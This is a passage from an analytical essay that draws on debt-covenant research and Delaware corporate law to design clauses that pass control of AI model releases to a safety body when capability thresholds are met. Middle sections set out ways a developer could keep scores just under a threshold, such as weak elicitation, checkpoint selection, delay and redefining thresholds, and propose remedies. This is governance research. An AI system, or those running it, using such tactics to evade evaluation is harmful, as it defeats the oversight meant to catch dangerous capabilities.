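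Anthropic's models pass most of its quick biology tests, so those tests may already be close to the point where they no longer distinguish one new model from another. METR's software tasks work better for weaker models but are unreliable for the strongest. A drafter should therefore consider each danger separately and use a score as the trigger only where the test still distinguishes between new models.

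## Results managed to stay just short of the threshold

A measure that worked well as a warning may become unreliable once a bad result means someone loses control. Suppose a loan limits a company's debt to four times its yearly earnings. The managers gain little by moving the ratio from 3.2 to 3.1, but moving it from 4.1 to 4.0 prevents the lender from taking control. They therefore have the most reason to influence the figure when it is close to the threshold, which is also when the lender most needs it to be accurate.

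Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, compared companies that breached a covenant with companies that had a similar risk of a breach but avoided it. They concluded that breaches harm shareholders, because lenders appear to use their control to make repayment more likely. This seems to conflict with Nini and colleagues' finding that shareholders did well after a breach. Either way, managers who fear for their budgets or jobs have their own reasons to avoid a breach.

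### Four ways to stay clear

In this illustration, a company owes 205 and earns 50, so its ratio is 4.1. It could get back within the limit in any of these ways:

| What the company changes | Example | New ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Its real activity | It cancels advertising that would have cost 2 | 205 ÷ 52 = 3.94 |
| Its reporting | It relabels 2 of ordinary costs as a one-off loss, which the loan's definition of earnings ignores | 205 ÷ 52 = 3.94 |
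| Its timing | It repays 5 from its cash the day before the test and borrows it again the day after | 200 ÷ 50 = 4.0 |
| The definition | It persuades the lender to count 2 of expected savings as earnings | 205 ÷ 52 = 3.94 |

A lender may welcome some of the changes a company makes to its operations to stay within its covenants. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) quotes the electronics company Vishay, which told investors that it could defer "capital expenditures and other discretionary spending" to stay within its covenants. In a 2021 draft of his study, Adler estimated that when earnings fall by 25%, the median listed US company cuts investment by 15% because the fall brings it closer to its threshold.

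Other real changes help nobody. Butt, Chamberlain and Sarkar, in *Accrual Manipulation and Real Earnings Management Activities around Debt Covenant Violation*, describe how a factory can raise its reported profit by making goods it cannot sell. Suppose it has fixed costs of 100 and sells 10 units. If it makes 10, each unit is assigned 10 of the fixed costs, and all 100 is deducted from profit. If it makes 20, each is assigned 5, so only 50 is deducted for the 10 it sells. The other 50 is counted in the value of the unsold stock, so reported profit is 50 higher on the same sales.

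Relabelling costs is harder to spot because total profit stays the same. *The Impact of Financial Covenants in Private Loan Contracts on Classification Shifting* found that companies did this when they were close to breaching a covenant based on earnings.

A change of definition usually needs the lender's consent, so it can be legitimate. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* cites earlier work in which Michael Roberts found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated 73% of loans before maturity, and that about half of those renegotiations changed covenants. But if a borrower gets its limit raised just before the test, the records never show a breach.

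### Counting the missing breaches

Nobody can tell from a single ratio of 3.98 whether managers adjusted it to stay short of the threshold. But if managers often do this, an unusual number of results across many loans should fall just on the safe side, a pattern called bunching.

To measure how often results are managed to stay just short of the threshold, researchers sort the results into narrow bins by distance from the threshold and count each bin. They set aside the bins nearest the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the others and extend the curve across the gap. This gives an estimate of how many results each bin would have held if crossing the threshold had no consequences. They then compare that estimate with the actual counts.

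Here is an invented example, where each count is a loan-quarter (one loan at one quarterly test):

| Bin | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just in breach | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Just clear | 100 | 145 | +45 |

If the missing 40 all moved to the safe side, then 40% of the results heading for a narrow breach avoided it. They would make up 28% of the 145 results just clear, but the count can't identify which ones they are. The remaining 5 might have come from deeper in breach, or from chance. If the results were independent, a bin with an expected count of 100 would typically vary by about 10. Chance could easily explain a difference of 5, but hardly 40 or 45. (Successive quarters at one company tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

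The answer also depends on bin width. If each bin were twice as wide and each added half held the normal 100, the counts would be 160 and 245 against an expected 200. The shortfall would drop from 40% to 20% even though the borrowers had behaved the same way.

### Evidence from loans

Early researchers often lacked loan terms, so they used a company's debt relative to its equity to guess how close it was to a breach. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, took covenant terms from Dealscan, a commercial database of loan agreements, and focused on net worth and current ratio covenants. They found clear support for the idea that managers act to avoid breaches, and that lenders set covenants tightly, as "trip wires".

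Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the work with different bin widths, calculations and statistical tests. The result generally held, although it was sensitive to the bin width. It also held for 2000 to 2019. But they found no support for it in the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to earnings.

This is probably because they had to estimate the ratios from standard accounting data. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* used 18,217 ratios that companies themselves reported alongside their contractual limits from 2000 to 2016. About 96% of the breaches indicated by the usual estimates had never happened. The true ratios also showed a large jump in the number of results at the threshold, which did not appear in the estimates. For debt relative to earnings, for example, 30.0% of the results used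 in one comparison were in the band just clear of the threshold and 0.6% were in the band just in breach.

That gap of fifty to one overstates the gaming. Borrowers agree to limits they expect to meet, so results just inside the limit would outnumber breaches even if nobody manipulated the figures. Lenders also loosen some limits in advance, and the researchers found moderate evidence of this. True ratios were available for only about a tenth of company-quarters, and those companies were larger and more indebted than the rest. Still, a smooth distribution should not drop so suddenly at the limit, where control is at stake.

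Studies of the accounts themselves look for accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale on credit. Butt and colleagues estimated the normal level for each industry and quarter from changes in revenue and the amount of equipment. They then calculated

abnormal accruals = actual accruals ÷ previous assets − normal accruals ÷ previous assets.

They studied breaches from 1996 to 2008 and found signs that managers had used accruals to raise reported earnings in the quarters before, during and after a breach. Changes to business operations appeared mainly in the quarter of the breach. An earlier study by Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo had found similar accounting choices, but in only 94 companies.

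This evidence is weaker than the bunching because it covers only companies that breached anyway, so it leaves out those whose managers succeeded in avoiding a breach. Customers of a struggling company may also pay late, which raises accruals without managers manipulating the accounts.

### Why bunching spoils comparisons at the threshold

Chava and Roberts estimated the effect of lender control by comparing companies on either side of a threshold. The comparison is fair only if companies do not choose which side they fall on.

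Suppose that, in the invented loan-quarters, a company normally invests 10, and the 40 that escaped a breach did so by cutting investment to 5. Average investment just clear of the threshold is then (105 × 10 + 40 × 5)/145 = 8.6. If lenders hold companies in breach to 8, a researcher will see a drop of 0.6, although the lenders cut investment by 2. The researcher could also overstate the lenders' effect if the better-run companies escape, because those left in breach might have invested less even without a lender's interference.

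*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* repeated the comparison with true ratios and added covenants on debt relative to earnings. Investment fell by 0.7 percentage points after a breach, a drop that was only marginally significant. When the researchers dropped the 2.3% of results furthest from the threshold, the fall shrank to 0.2 points. When they kept only results within 50% of the threshold, investment rose by 0.1 points. Neither of these two estimates differs reliably from zero. The researchers accept that companies in breach invest less, but they do not accept that the comparison shows the breach is the cause.

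They also undermine the reason for relying on current ratios, which was that the ratio seemed to have a standard definition. In most of the false breaches they checked, the contract counted unused credit as a short-term asset, which the standard accounting data leave out.

The new estimates rest on only 158 true breaches among 14,623 results, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect close to the threshold. Chava and Roberts have since argued that a jump in the distribution does not prove manipulation, and that cutting investment to avoid a breach is itself a sign that control matters. Both points are reasonable, but the 1% fall they originally estimated now deserves less confidence. The evidence from rewritten loan terms, and from breaches that companies disclosed themselves, is more reliable.

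### What an AI developer could do

Bunching would be nearly impossible to detect in AI test results. If 12 developers each tested four models a year, and the 48 results were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about five. A 40% shortfall in one bin would be two missing results, which could easily happen by chance. Outsiders have to look at how the developer produced each result instead.

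Suppose control passes to a safety board if a developer's model scores 70 on an agreed test. The developer's staff try a few prompts and tools, get 66 and stop, although another month of work would have produced 74. They haven't falsified anything, and an outsider who sees only the 66 could not tell whether they stopped to stay below 70 or simply ran out of time. It is well documented that scores depend on this kind of effort, but the idea that developers hold it back because of a threshold is conjecture.

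The staff could also choose which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to test. An August checkpoint might score 67 and the final model 73. This is also conjecture, and one documented case is evidence against it, since OpenAI let METR test the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Delay would be just as easy. Anthropic has some influence over when its 30-day period for analysing a riskier internal model starts, because it judges whether the model is riskier. This opportunity is documented, but that doesn't show anyone has used it.

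Redefinition is the best documented of these possibilities. Anthropic revised its thresholds three times between April and July 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in developers' safety frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification, but they do not show that anyone weakened a commitment to let a particular model pass. They point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible revision from weakening unless the developer publishes what it changed and why.

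A threshold can move even if no one edits it. Several developers in the same study measure risk relative to their competitors, so if each tolerates a little more risk because its rivals do, the standard falls for all of them.

Finally, a developer could size a training run to finish just below a compute threshold. If the threshold were 100 units, it might train with 99 and let the model use more computing power when it answers. It is also conjecture that any developer has planned a run this way, but the tactic closely resembles a borrower's decision to defer spending.

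Some of these changes would be welcome. If a developer stays below a biology threshold by removing dangerous material from the training data, and the model actually loses the ability being measured, the clause has worked. A drafter should care about changes that lower the score without reducing the danger.

### Developers that declare a threshold met

A pattern in the public record seems to contradict all this. Borrowers do not usually volunteer that they might be in breach, but several developers have added safeguards when they merely could not rule out a danger, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra when it could have run more tests and said nothing.

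But these developers kept control after the declaration. They had to pay for safeguards and perhaps wait, and then they themselves decided when the safeguards were good enough.

As an illustration, suppose a release is worth 100 to the leadership, and declaring that the threshold has been met triggers safeguards that reduce this value by 10. If the leadership keeps quiet, it has a one in five chance of being exposed and losing 100. The expected loss from silence is therefore 20, so a leadership that keeps control of the release decision will declare. If a declaration also passes that decision to a safety board with a 30% chance of refusing, the expected loss from declaring rises to 10 + 30 = 40, and the leadership does better by keeping quiet.

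So the record of cautious declarations does not show whether leaders would be as candid under a contingent control right. Leaders who fear a catastrophe have a reason to declare, which the example leaves out, and some might be glad to share the blame for a hard decision. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra though no outsider had forced it to, and that is a larger sacrifice than adding safeguards. A drafter should welcome voluntary declarations but write a clause that works without them.

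A party that gains from declaring the condition met has the opposite incentive. Under OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft, the risk was that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

### Remedies and what they cost

Outside testing most directly addresses weak effort and selective reporting, since the tester gains nothing from a low score. However, the tester needs deep access, and the developer must accept some delay and some risk to its secrets. A tester that depends on the developer for future work may also be lenient.

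Testing can also lead developers to game another part of the process. Butt and colleagues cite a study by John Graham and others in which managers preferred changing the company's real activity to changing its accounts, because auditors and regulators were less likely to question changes in activity. Similarly, a developer that cannot influence the test could still influence when the tester receives the model.

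Random test dates make it harder to stay under a threshold only when tested. A borrower that repays debt for one day each quarter to pass a scheduled test would have to keep it repaid all quarter if the lender could test on any day. Similarly, an outside tester could choose at random which model checkpoints to examine. These tests interrupt the developer's work, and random selection may miss the most dangerous version, so the clause still needs a compulsory test of the final model before release.

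If any one of several measures can trigger the transfer, a developer has to suppress all of them to prevent it, but false alarms also become more likely. If each measure wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three flags it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Requiring two of the three to flag the model would cut this to 2.8%, but the developer would then need to suppress only two measures.

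A safety margin sets the trigger below the level that worries the parties. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, but they also help against gaming. If the real concern begins at 70 and staff could shave 5 points off a score, a trigger at 60 would still catch a model whose true score was 70. Some developers might start shaving scores to 59, but those models' true scores would be at most 64. The lower trigger also sends more harmless models to the board.

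Graduated transfer, as in some venture capital contracts, gives the developer less to lose at each threshold. Suppose the leadership counts losing full control as a loss of 90 and lowering a score by a few points as a loss of 40. With a single threshold, it would lose less by lowering the score, but this is no longer true if there are three thresholds that each carry a loss of 30 and lowering the score can avoid only one of them. The drawbacks are that the board has limited powers at the lower thresholds and the parties have three thresholds to argue over.

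Fixing thresholds in advance prevents the leadership from changing one after seeing a result. But tests go out of date, and lenders and borrowers frequently renegotiate loans, which suggests that parties often need to revise their terms. A reasonable compromise is to apply a new threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. Models already in training would keep the outdated threshold, even though they may be the ones that exposed the problem.

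A developer must also not gain by withholding a result. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. For a company that raises billions, that is a small price for keeping control of a release. In the illustration about declarations, the loss from exposure would have to exceed 200 to make silence the worse choice, though a smaller loss could be enough if exposure were more likely.

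A simpler penalty is to let control pass when a result is missing, late or incomplete, since no court then has to set a fine. This will sometimes punish an honest developer whose test equipment failed, so the clause should allow one short extension, which the outside tester, not the developer, can grant.

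## Who should receive control

A clause with a sound trigger can still fail if it gives control to the wrong party. *A Theory of Debt and Equity* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1994) gives a reason to prefer a party biased towards caution, at least after bad news, over the more obvious choice of a neutral party who gives benefits and harms their proper weight.

One explanation for why companies have both shareholders and creditors is that the two groups treat managers differently. Shareholders gain from a successful gamble and creditors do not, so shareholders tend to leave managers alone, while creditors are more willing to interfere. If poor results put creditors in charge, managers who dislike interference have a reason to avoid poor results.

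### How the threat works beforehand

Hart illustrates the idea with a company that costs 56 to set up and soon earns 50. It will earn another 90 if it survives a crisis. Overcoming the crisis could cost from 0 to 200, with every amount equally likely. Investors want to save the company only if that costs less than 90. The manager wants to save it whatever the cost, so he hoards cash. An investor with control can force him to pay the cash out, but intervening takes time and effort worth 18 to her.

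If a single shareholder has control, the manager pays out 10, which is just enough to keep her from intervening. The company is then worth 52.25 to investors, so nobody will invest the 56 required.

Now suppose the company also owes a creditor 20. The creditor can intervene at the same cost as the shareholder, but she gains nothing by leaving cash in the company because later earnings go to the shareholder. If the manager pays her less than 20, she will intervene and take the rest, plus her costs. He therefore pays the 20 and keeps 30. The shareholder could gain only 14.25 by seizing what remains, so she does not intervene. The company is now worth exactly 56 and gets its funding, and the creditor never has to intervene.

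The creditor's threat to intervene can fail if someone buys her off. If the manager paid the creditor only 10, intervening would gain the creditor 10 and cost the shareholder about 16, so the shareholder would rather settle the debt herself. A manager who expected this would not pay the full 20. Hart replies that the threat survives if the shareholder has to decide before the manager does. For an AI developer, the danger is that investors or a friendly minister will persuade the safety body not to intervene once a valuable release is in doubt. The leadership will take care beforehand only if it expects the body to resist such pressure.

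The right recipient also depends on the remedy needed. *The Disciplinary Role of Debt and Equity Contracts* argues that investors should discipline a manager in the least costly way, and that shareholders should have control from the outset if that way is to replace him. Similarly, a body that is good at refusing dangerous releases may be a poor choice to pick a developer's next chief executive.

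### Bias before and after the trigger

In this illustration, releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 but might cause a harm of 100. Whoever decides learns p, the probability of that harm. Release is right when the expected harm, 100p, is less than 10, which means p is below 0.10.

The developer's leadership bears only a fifth of the harm, so it weighs a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 20p and releases any model with p below 0.50. A safety body will take the blame for harm but sees little of the benefit, so it counts only a fifth of it. It weighs a benefit of 2 against an expected harm of 100p and releases a model only when p is below 0.02.

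Suppose that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.10 for models that have not met the trigger, and anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55 for models that have. The expected loss is the average cost of wrong decisions:

| Who decides | Releases when p is below | Expected loss before the trigger | Expected loss after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, bearing a fifth of the harm | 0.50 | 0 | 16 |
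| Safety body, counting a fifth of the benefit | 0.02 | 3.2 | 0.25 |

Before the trigger, the leadership releases every model, which is always the right decision. The body wrongly refuses the 80% of models with p between 0.02 and 0.10. Each refusal loses 4 on average, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

After the trigger, the leadership wrongly releases models with p between 0.10 and 0.50, which are again 80% of all models. Their average p is 0.30, so on average each release causes 30 in expected harm and brings in 10, for a net loss of 20. The leadership's expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 20 = 16. The body refuses every model, which is wrong only for the 10% with p below 0.10. Releasing these would have gained 2.5 each on average, so the body's expected loss is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

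Neither party is a good permanent decision-maker. If control moves at the trigger, though, each decides only where its bias does little damage.

A neutral party would lose nothing in either column, so the case for a cautious one has to rest partly on the incentive it gives the leadership to make models safe. A model that stays clear of the trigger is worth 9 to the leadership on average, counting only the leadership's own gains and losses. A model that meets the trigger is worth 4.05 if the leadership keeps control, 0.85 if a neutral party decides, and 0 if the safety body decides. Making a model safe enough to stay clear of the trigger is therefore worth 4.95, 8.15 or 9 to the leadership, respectively.

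The first 4.95 of the incentive exists even if the leadership keeps control. Losing the decision to a neutral party adds 3.2, and the recipient's bias toward caution adds only the last 0.85. That is too little to justify seeking out the most cautious recipient available, but it also means that a drafter who cannot find a neutral party loses little by choosing a cautious one. The larger incentive also rewards a developer for understating a test score, which is one more reason to have outsiders run the test.

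### When the leadership already has enough to lose

The case for a transfer depends on how much of the harm the leadership bears. If it bore 80%, it would compare 10 with 80p and release a model only when p was below 0.125. After the trigger, it would be wrong about 5% of models, with an average loss of 1.25 on each, so its expected loss would be about 0.06. The safety body's expected loss is 0.25, so the transfer would make decisions slightly worse.

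The two do equally well when the leadership bears two thirds of the harm. Strict liability or compulsory insurance might therefore achieve what a transfer of control would, without setting up a new body. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the harm costs 100 and the company has assets of 30, a court can make it bear at most 30% of the harm, however strict the law is. A transfer is more useful for harms that are large relative to the developer's assets, which are the harms capability thresholds mostly cover.

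### A recipient that makes mistakes

So far the safety body has carried out its own policy perfectly. Suppose instead that, with probability e, it releases a model it should have refused by its own standard, perhaps because it misread the evidence. Releasing every model that met the trigger would cost 20.25 on average, so the body's expected loss becomes

0.25(1 − e) + 20.25e = 0.25 + 20e.

This is below the leadership's 16 only if e is less than about 0.79. A body that errs often can therefore still do better than a leadership that bears a fifth of the harm. The body's advantage is much smaller when the leadership bears more of the harm. If the body errs one time in ten, its expected loss is 2.25, the same as that of a leadership that bears 40% of the harm.

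#### Lenders who know the industry

Evidence from loans suggests that competence matters a great deal. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2019) uses confidential US census records to examine which parts of a company shrink after it breaches a covenant. The data include about 2 million yearly records of individual workplaces, such as factories and shops, from 1996 to 2009.

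Companies that breached a covenant cut employment by about 4 percentage points compared with similar companies that had not. The cuts were 9.3 points at workplaces outside the main business and 10.7 points at unproductive ones. Projects started by the current chief executive were cut about twice as much as others, and workplaces near his childhood home lost their earlier protection. Risky workplaces shrank almost only if they were also unproductive, so lenders do not seem to have cut risk indiscriminately.

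This pattern appeared only where the main lender had experience in the industry, and lending to just one other company in the industry was enough to count. Ersahin and colleagues got similar results when they instead used whether the lender had a large share of the industry's loans. In industries with little competition, where managers have more room for waste, workplaces cut employment by 13.4 points after a breach if the lender was experienced, and showed no clear change if it was not.

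The main results use breaches that companies disclosed, so they avoid the false breaches that distort estimates from standard accounting data. They still can't fully separate knowledge from motive, because a bank that lends widely to an industry may know more about it but also has more future business there to protect. Either explanation favours giving control to a party with a lasting involvement in AI over a panel of distinguished outsiders.

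#### Lenders who have bought insurance

A lender that protects itself with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults, may have the wrong incentives. Suppose a bank has lent 100 and expects to recover 80 if it helps the borrower and 50 if it forces a bankruptcy. Without insurance, it will help. If a swap would cover any loss after a default, the bank recovers the full 100 through bankruptcy and so prefers it. Economists call such a lender an empty creditor because it still has control over the borrower but no longer has a stake in the borrower's survival.

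Chakraborty, Chava and Ganduri (2023), in *Credit Default Swaps and Lender Incentives in Bank Debt Renegotiations*, looked for this behaviour in loans from 1996 to 2020, using an initial sample of 2,345 companies, 278 of which had swaps trading on their debt at some point. After a breach, companies without swaps cut investment by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points of capital per quarter. Those with swaps maintained or increased investment and were no more likely to default. The result held when the researchers compared the same bank and borrower before and after swaps began trading.

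Bondholders seem to behave differently. Earlier research by Andras Danis found that companies with swaps had more trouble renegotiating their bonds and were more likely to go bankrupt. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that banks are more restrained because they lend repeatedly, know their borrowers well and can coordinate through a lead bank. They also suggest that a borrower has less reason to exaggerate its financial trouble to a lender that can afford a default. A breach is therefore more likely to reflect real trouble, and the bank can respond by helping.

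This gives some support to the idea of a tough recipient, but the evidence is indirect. The data record whether swaps traded on a company's debt, but not whether its own bank had bought any, and they rarely record what the bank did after a breach. Companies with swaps also tend to be larger. The comparison relies on estimated ratios, which risks counting false breaches.

A safety body loses nothing by refusing a release, and in that respect it resembles the insured bank. If reputation and repeated dealings restrain such banks, they might restrain a safety body too. This is an argument for a standing body, which will also review the developer's next model and would have to live with any reputation it earned for unreasonable refusals.

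### Comparing the candidates

None of the likely recipients has yet taken over a release decision after a capability test, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Candidate | Likely bias | Expertise | Speed | Access to information | Liability for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Towards the company, especially if members own shares | Varies, but it can hire staff | Days | Good, though mostly through management | Directors owe their duties mainly to the company |
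| Trust | Towards caution, if trustees own no shares | Low without its own staff | Days to weeks | Whatever the company must give it | Mostly reputation |
| Outside evaluator | Towards whoever pays it | High in testing, lower in weighing benefits | Days, if already inside | High, if the contract secures it | Its contract and its reputation |
| Regulator | Towards caution, though politics can reverse this | Uneven | Often slow | It can demand documents by law | Political blame more than damages |
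| Rival developers | Towards refusal, or towards mutual leniency | Very high | Fast | Poor, since the developer will guard its secrets | The developer might sue |

A board committee is the easiest recipient to set up, and it already knows the company. But the people with the best information are the ones whose release it may refuse. *Unfriendly Creditors* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2014) models this as a choice between two kinds of board. A board that is friendly to the chief executive monitors him less closely than an unfriendly one but hears more from him, which helps when projects are complicated. Creditors prefer an unfriendly board when money is short. Consistent with this, the number of independent directors rises by about 30% after a breach.

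AI models are complicated, so an independent but hostile committee could make many more errors if staff were reluctant to talk to it. In the illustration, if this reluctance raised the committee's error rate from 0.1 to 0.5, its expected loss would rise from 2.25 to 10.25. That would still be better than leaving the decision with the leadership, but it would remove most of the gain. The committee therefore needs a right to see test results and interview staff privately, so that it does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

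Trustees who own no shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, have fewer reasons to favour a release. But if they meet only occasionally and have no technical staff, they will struggle to judge a disputed biology test in a few days. This problem is easier to fix with money than a committee's conflicts of interest are.

An outside evaluator has the opposite strengths, but letting the people who tested the model also decide what to do with it creates two problems. Nobody would check the test, and a developer might win the evaluator over. Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, considers paying a monitor in share options that are worth having only if the monitor has learned something about the company. This gives the monitor a reason to investigate, but it fails if the company bribes the monitor to report good news regardless of the findings. He suggests this may be why companies rely on the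 stock market's valuation instead, since a manager can't easily corrupt everyone who trades the shares.

There is no market price for the danger of an unreleased model. The closest substitute may be for the party that would receive control to hire more than one evaluator, with money the developer must provide regardless of what the evaluators report.

A regulator is the only candidate that a developer cannot dismiss, and the European Commission can already order a withdrawal. However, regulators can be slow to act, and their policy may change with the government. Private parties also cannot give a regulator powers by contract, so a contract can name one as the recipient of control only if the law lets it accept the role.

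Rival developers are the worst choice to make the decision, even though they would understand the evidence best. A competitor gains from every week a release is delayed. If the arrangement is mutual, each company may instead approve the others' models in the hope of getting the same treatment. Competition authorities are also unlikely to welcome companies deciding when their rivals' products reach the market. Experts from rival developers could still advise another recipient if they have no connection to a competing release.

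Liability can change any of these biases. A body that has to pay for harmful releases, but never for wrongful refusals, will become more cautious than its members would otherwise be. If the developer can sue over refusals, the body may hesitate to refuse. Lenders face a similar risk, since courts may rank a creditor's claims below others' if it interferes too much, as Ferreira and colleagues note. A sensible clause would bar the developer from suing over an honest decision but keep members liable for approving a model without looking at the evidence.

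For most developers, the best recipient available now is probably a committee or trust whose members own no shares, with its own technical staff and the right to choose the outside evaluator. A regulator would be a stronger choice where the law provides for one that has the necessary skills.

### Would a safety body refuse everything?

A body that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products has an incentive to refuse to approve releases. It may also win more funding and attention by finding danger. Developers can fairly object that giving control to such a body amounts to banning releases.

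In the illustration, they would be right, because the safety body refuses every model that has met the trigger, and a fixed ban would produce the same decisions at less expense. But this excess caution loses only 0.25 per model, because few models that meet the trigger are safe enough to release. A body that counted 80% of the benefit would release models with p below 0.08 and reduce the loss to 0.04.

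The objection becomes stronger if many harmless models meet the trigger. Suppose that some of the models that meet it come from the safer group, with p between 0 and 0.10. The body loses 3.2 on each of these and 0.25 on each of the rest, while the leadership loses nothing on the harmless ones and 16 on each of the rest. The transfer still does better as long as harmless models make up less than about 83% of those that meet the trigger. Above that, the drafter should fix the trigger before considering who receives control.

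A drafter can also weaken the body's incentives to refuse. Its budget should not depend on how many dangers it finds, and it should have to publish its reasons and say what would change its mind. A second duty, such as promoting useful AI, might also make it less inclined to refuse, but outsiders would find it harder to hold the body to account for balancing two tasks than for doing one. Tirole sees similar problems in companies that serve many groups at once. He argues that their managers lack a clear mission and that sharing control among the groups leads to deadlock.

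### Would an inexpert body defer to the developer?

The opposite worry is that the body will approve everything. Tirole points out that boards often rubber-stamp what top managers have already decided, so a party can have the formal right to decide but little real control. A safety body that depends on the developer's engineers to explain each result could end up in the same position.

In the illustration, deference does less damage than random error. If the body follows the leadership's advice half the time and its own policy otherwise, its expected loss is about 8.1, halfway between the leadership's loss and the loss under its own policy. A body that always deferred would do no worse than the leadership alone, which refuses the most dangerous models, whereas a body that made random mistakes would release some of them.

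But a deferential body has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Its approval may reassure the public when nobody independent has examined the model, and the leadership can share the blame with it if something goes wrong. A deferential body also removes the threat that was supposed to make the leadership careful beforehand.

The body may judge better if it reads the outside evaluator's report and writes down a provisional view before the leadership presents its case. It will then at least know when it has changed its mind and why. Experience with other developers' models should also help, since only a small difference in experience separated the effective lenders from the rest.

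A useful way to check whether the body defers to the leadership is to see if it has ever asked for a test or safeguard that the leadership had not already proposed. Counting refusals is less useful and could mislead, because a credible body may rarely have to refuse anything, like the creditor in Hart's example who never intervenes.

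## Making the transfer binding, and handing control back

A competent safety body achieves little if the developer's leadership can release a model without its approval or rewrite the clause the week before a test. A drafter can put the clause in the company's charter, a contract with an outsider, or a law instead of relying on an internal policy.

### Votes and promises about votes

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets out its share classes and its directors' powers. *The Law of Contingent Control in Venture Capital* (Pereira, 2024) compares two ways to move control between founders and investors. They can build the change into the shares, so that the investors hold more votes once the condition is met. Or they can sign a shareholders' agreement, in which the founders keep their votes but promise to cast them in an agreed way.

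The difference matters when someone breaks the agreement. Suppose a founder with 60 of 100 votes promises to vote with the investors if the company misses a target, then votes against them. An agreement binds only those who signed it, so the officers who count the votes don't have to follow it. The founder wins the vote, and the investors usually have to sue for damages.

Many countries make the stronger method difficult. Pereira found that most forbid separate share classes from electing their own directors, or do not treat such arrangements as binding. Some limit how many votes a share can carry. Companies there rely on agreements instead, and a few countries, including Colombia and the Netherlands, have procedures that make these agreements binding on the company itself.

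Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, gives drafters more freedom. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter can assign board powers to other people. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so a panel of outside biologists could advise the committee but not vote on its decisions.

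The charter can also make the assignment conditional. The Delaware Code lets a charter term depend on outside facts, including a finding by any person or body, as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the term. The charter could therefore name an outside tester and pass the release decision to a safety body when that tester reports a score of 70.

A company's charter can also change the weight of directors' votes. Suppose a safety body elects three of the company's seven directors. If the charter gives each of them two votes on a release once the trigger is met, they hold six of the ten votes. They can then decide on that release without gaining control of budgets or hiring.

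Giving the safety body its own class of share also protects the clause from amendment. Under the Delaware Code, a class votes separately on any charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights. But the separate vote covers only rights that belong to the class. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) reports that Fox and Snap did not need a class vote to shield their officers from some damages claims. The drafter should therefore write the power over releases into the terms of the safety body's share.

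A company may also avoid a voting rule by changing its legal home. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter that required a two-thirds vote to amend certain provisions. In 2024 its board proposed converting it to a Nevada corporation, with a charter that would conflict with some of those provisions. According to Justia's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. He needed about 2% of the remaining votes for a simple majority, but about 35% for two thirds. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, ruled that a simple majority was enough to approve the conversion. A clause's protection should therefore cover mergers and conversions as well as amendments.

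Directors' legal duties set a further limit. Directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. Pereira adds that, under influential Delaware decisions, directors should put ordinary shareholders ahead of the class that elected them. A director chosen by a safety body might therefore hesitate to block a profitable release. The risk is smaller in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

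### What a Delaware board can sign away

The investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement in 2014 that required its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision. A pension fund sued in 2023, arguing that the agreement took away powers that belonged to the board. The Court of Chancery agreed in February 2024 and held many of the terms void, meaning they had never had any effect and nothing could repair them.

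Delaware's legislature responded that year by amending the Delaware Code to let a company agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. The agreement still cannot conflict with the company's charter or contain terms that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

The amendment did not apply to the Moelis case, and on 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so they were only voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The pension fund had waited nine years, and the limit was three years, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. The court did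 not decide whether the terms had broken the rule that the board manages the company.

An AI developer can therefore be fairly confident that a consent agreement with a stockholder is valid. A safety body could buy one share and sign the agreement itself, or an investor could sign one that requires the body's consent. A contract with a body that owns no shares falls outside the 2024 provision, so a court might still find that it takes too much power from the board. Putting the transfer in the charter avoids that risk.

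A consent right can also contain an exception that weakens it. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement over an agreement that gave an insurance company's founders and their partners a veto over many board decisions. The settlement lets the board act without their consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require it to. The board must normally give them notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its decision in court.

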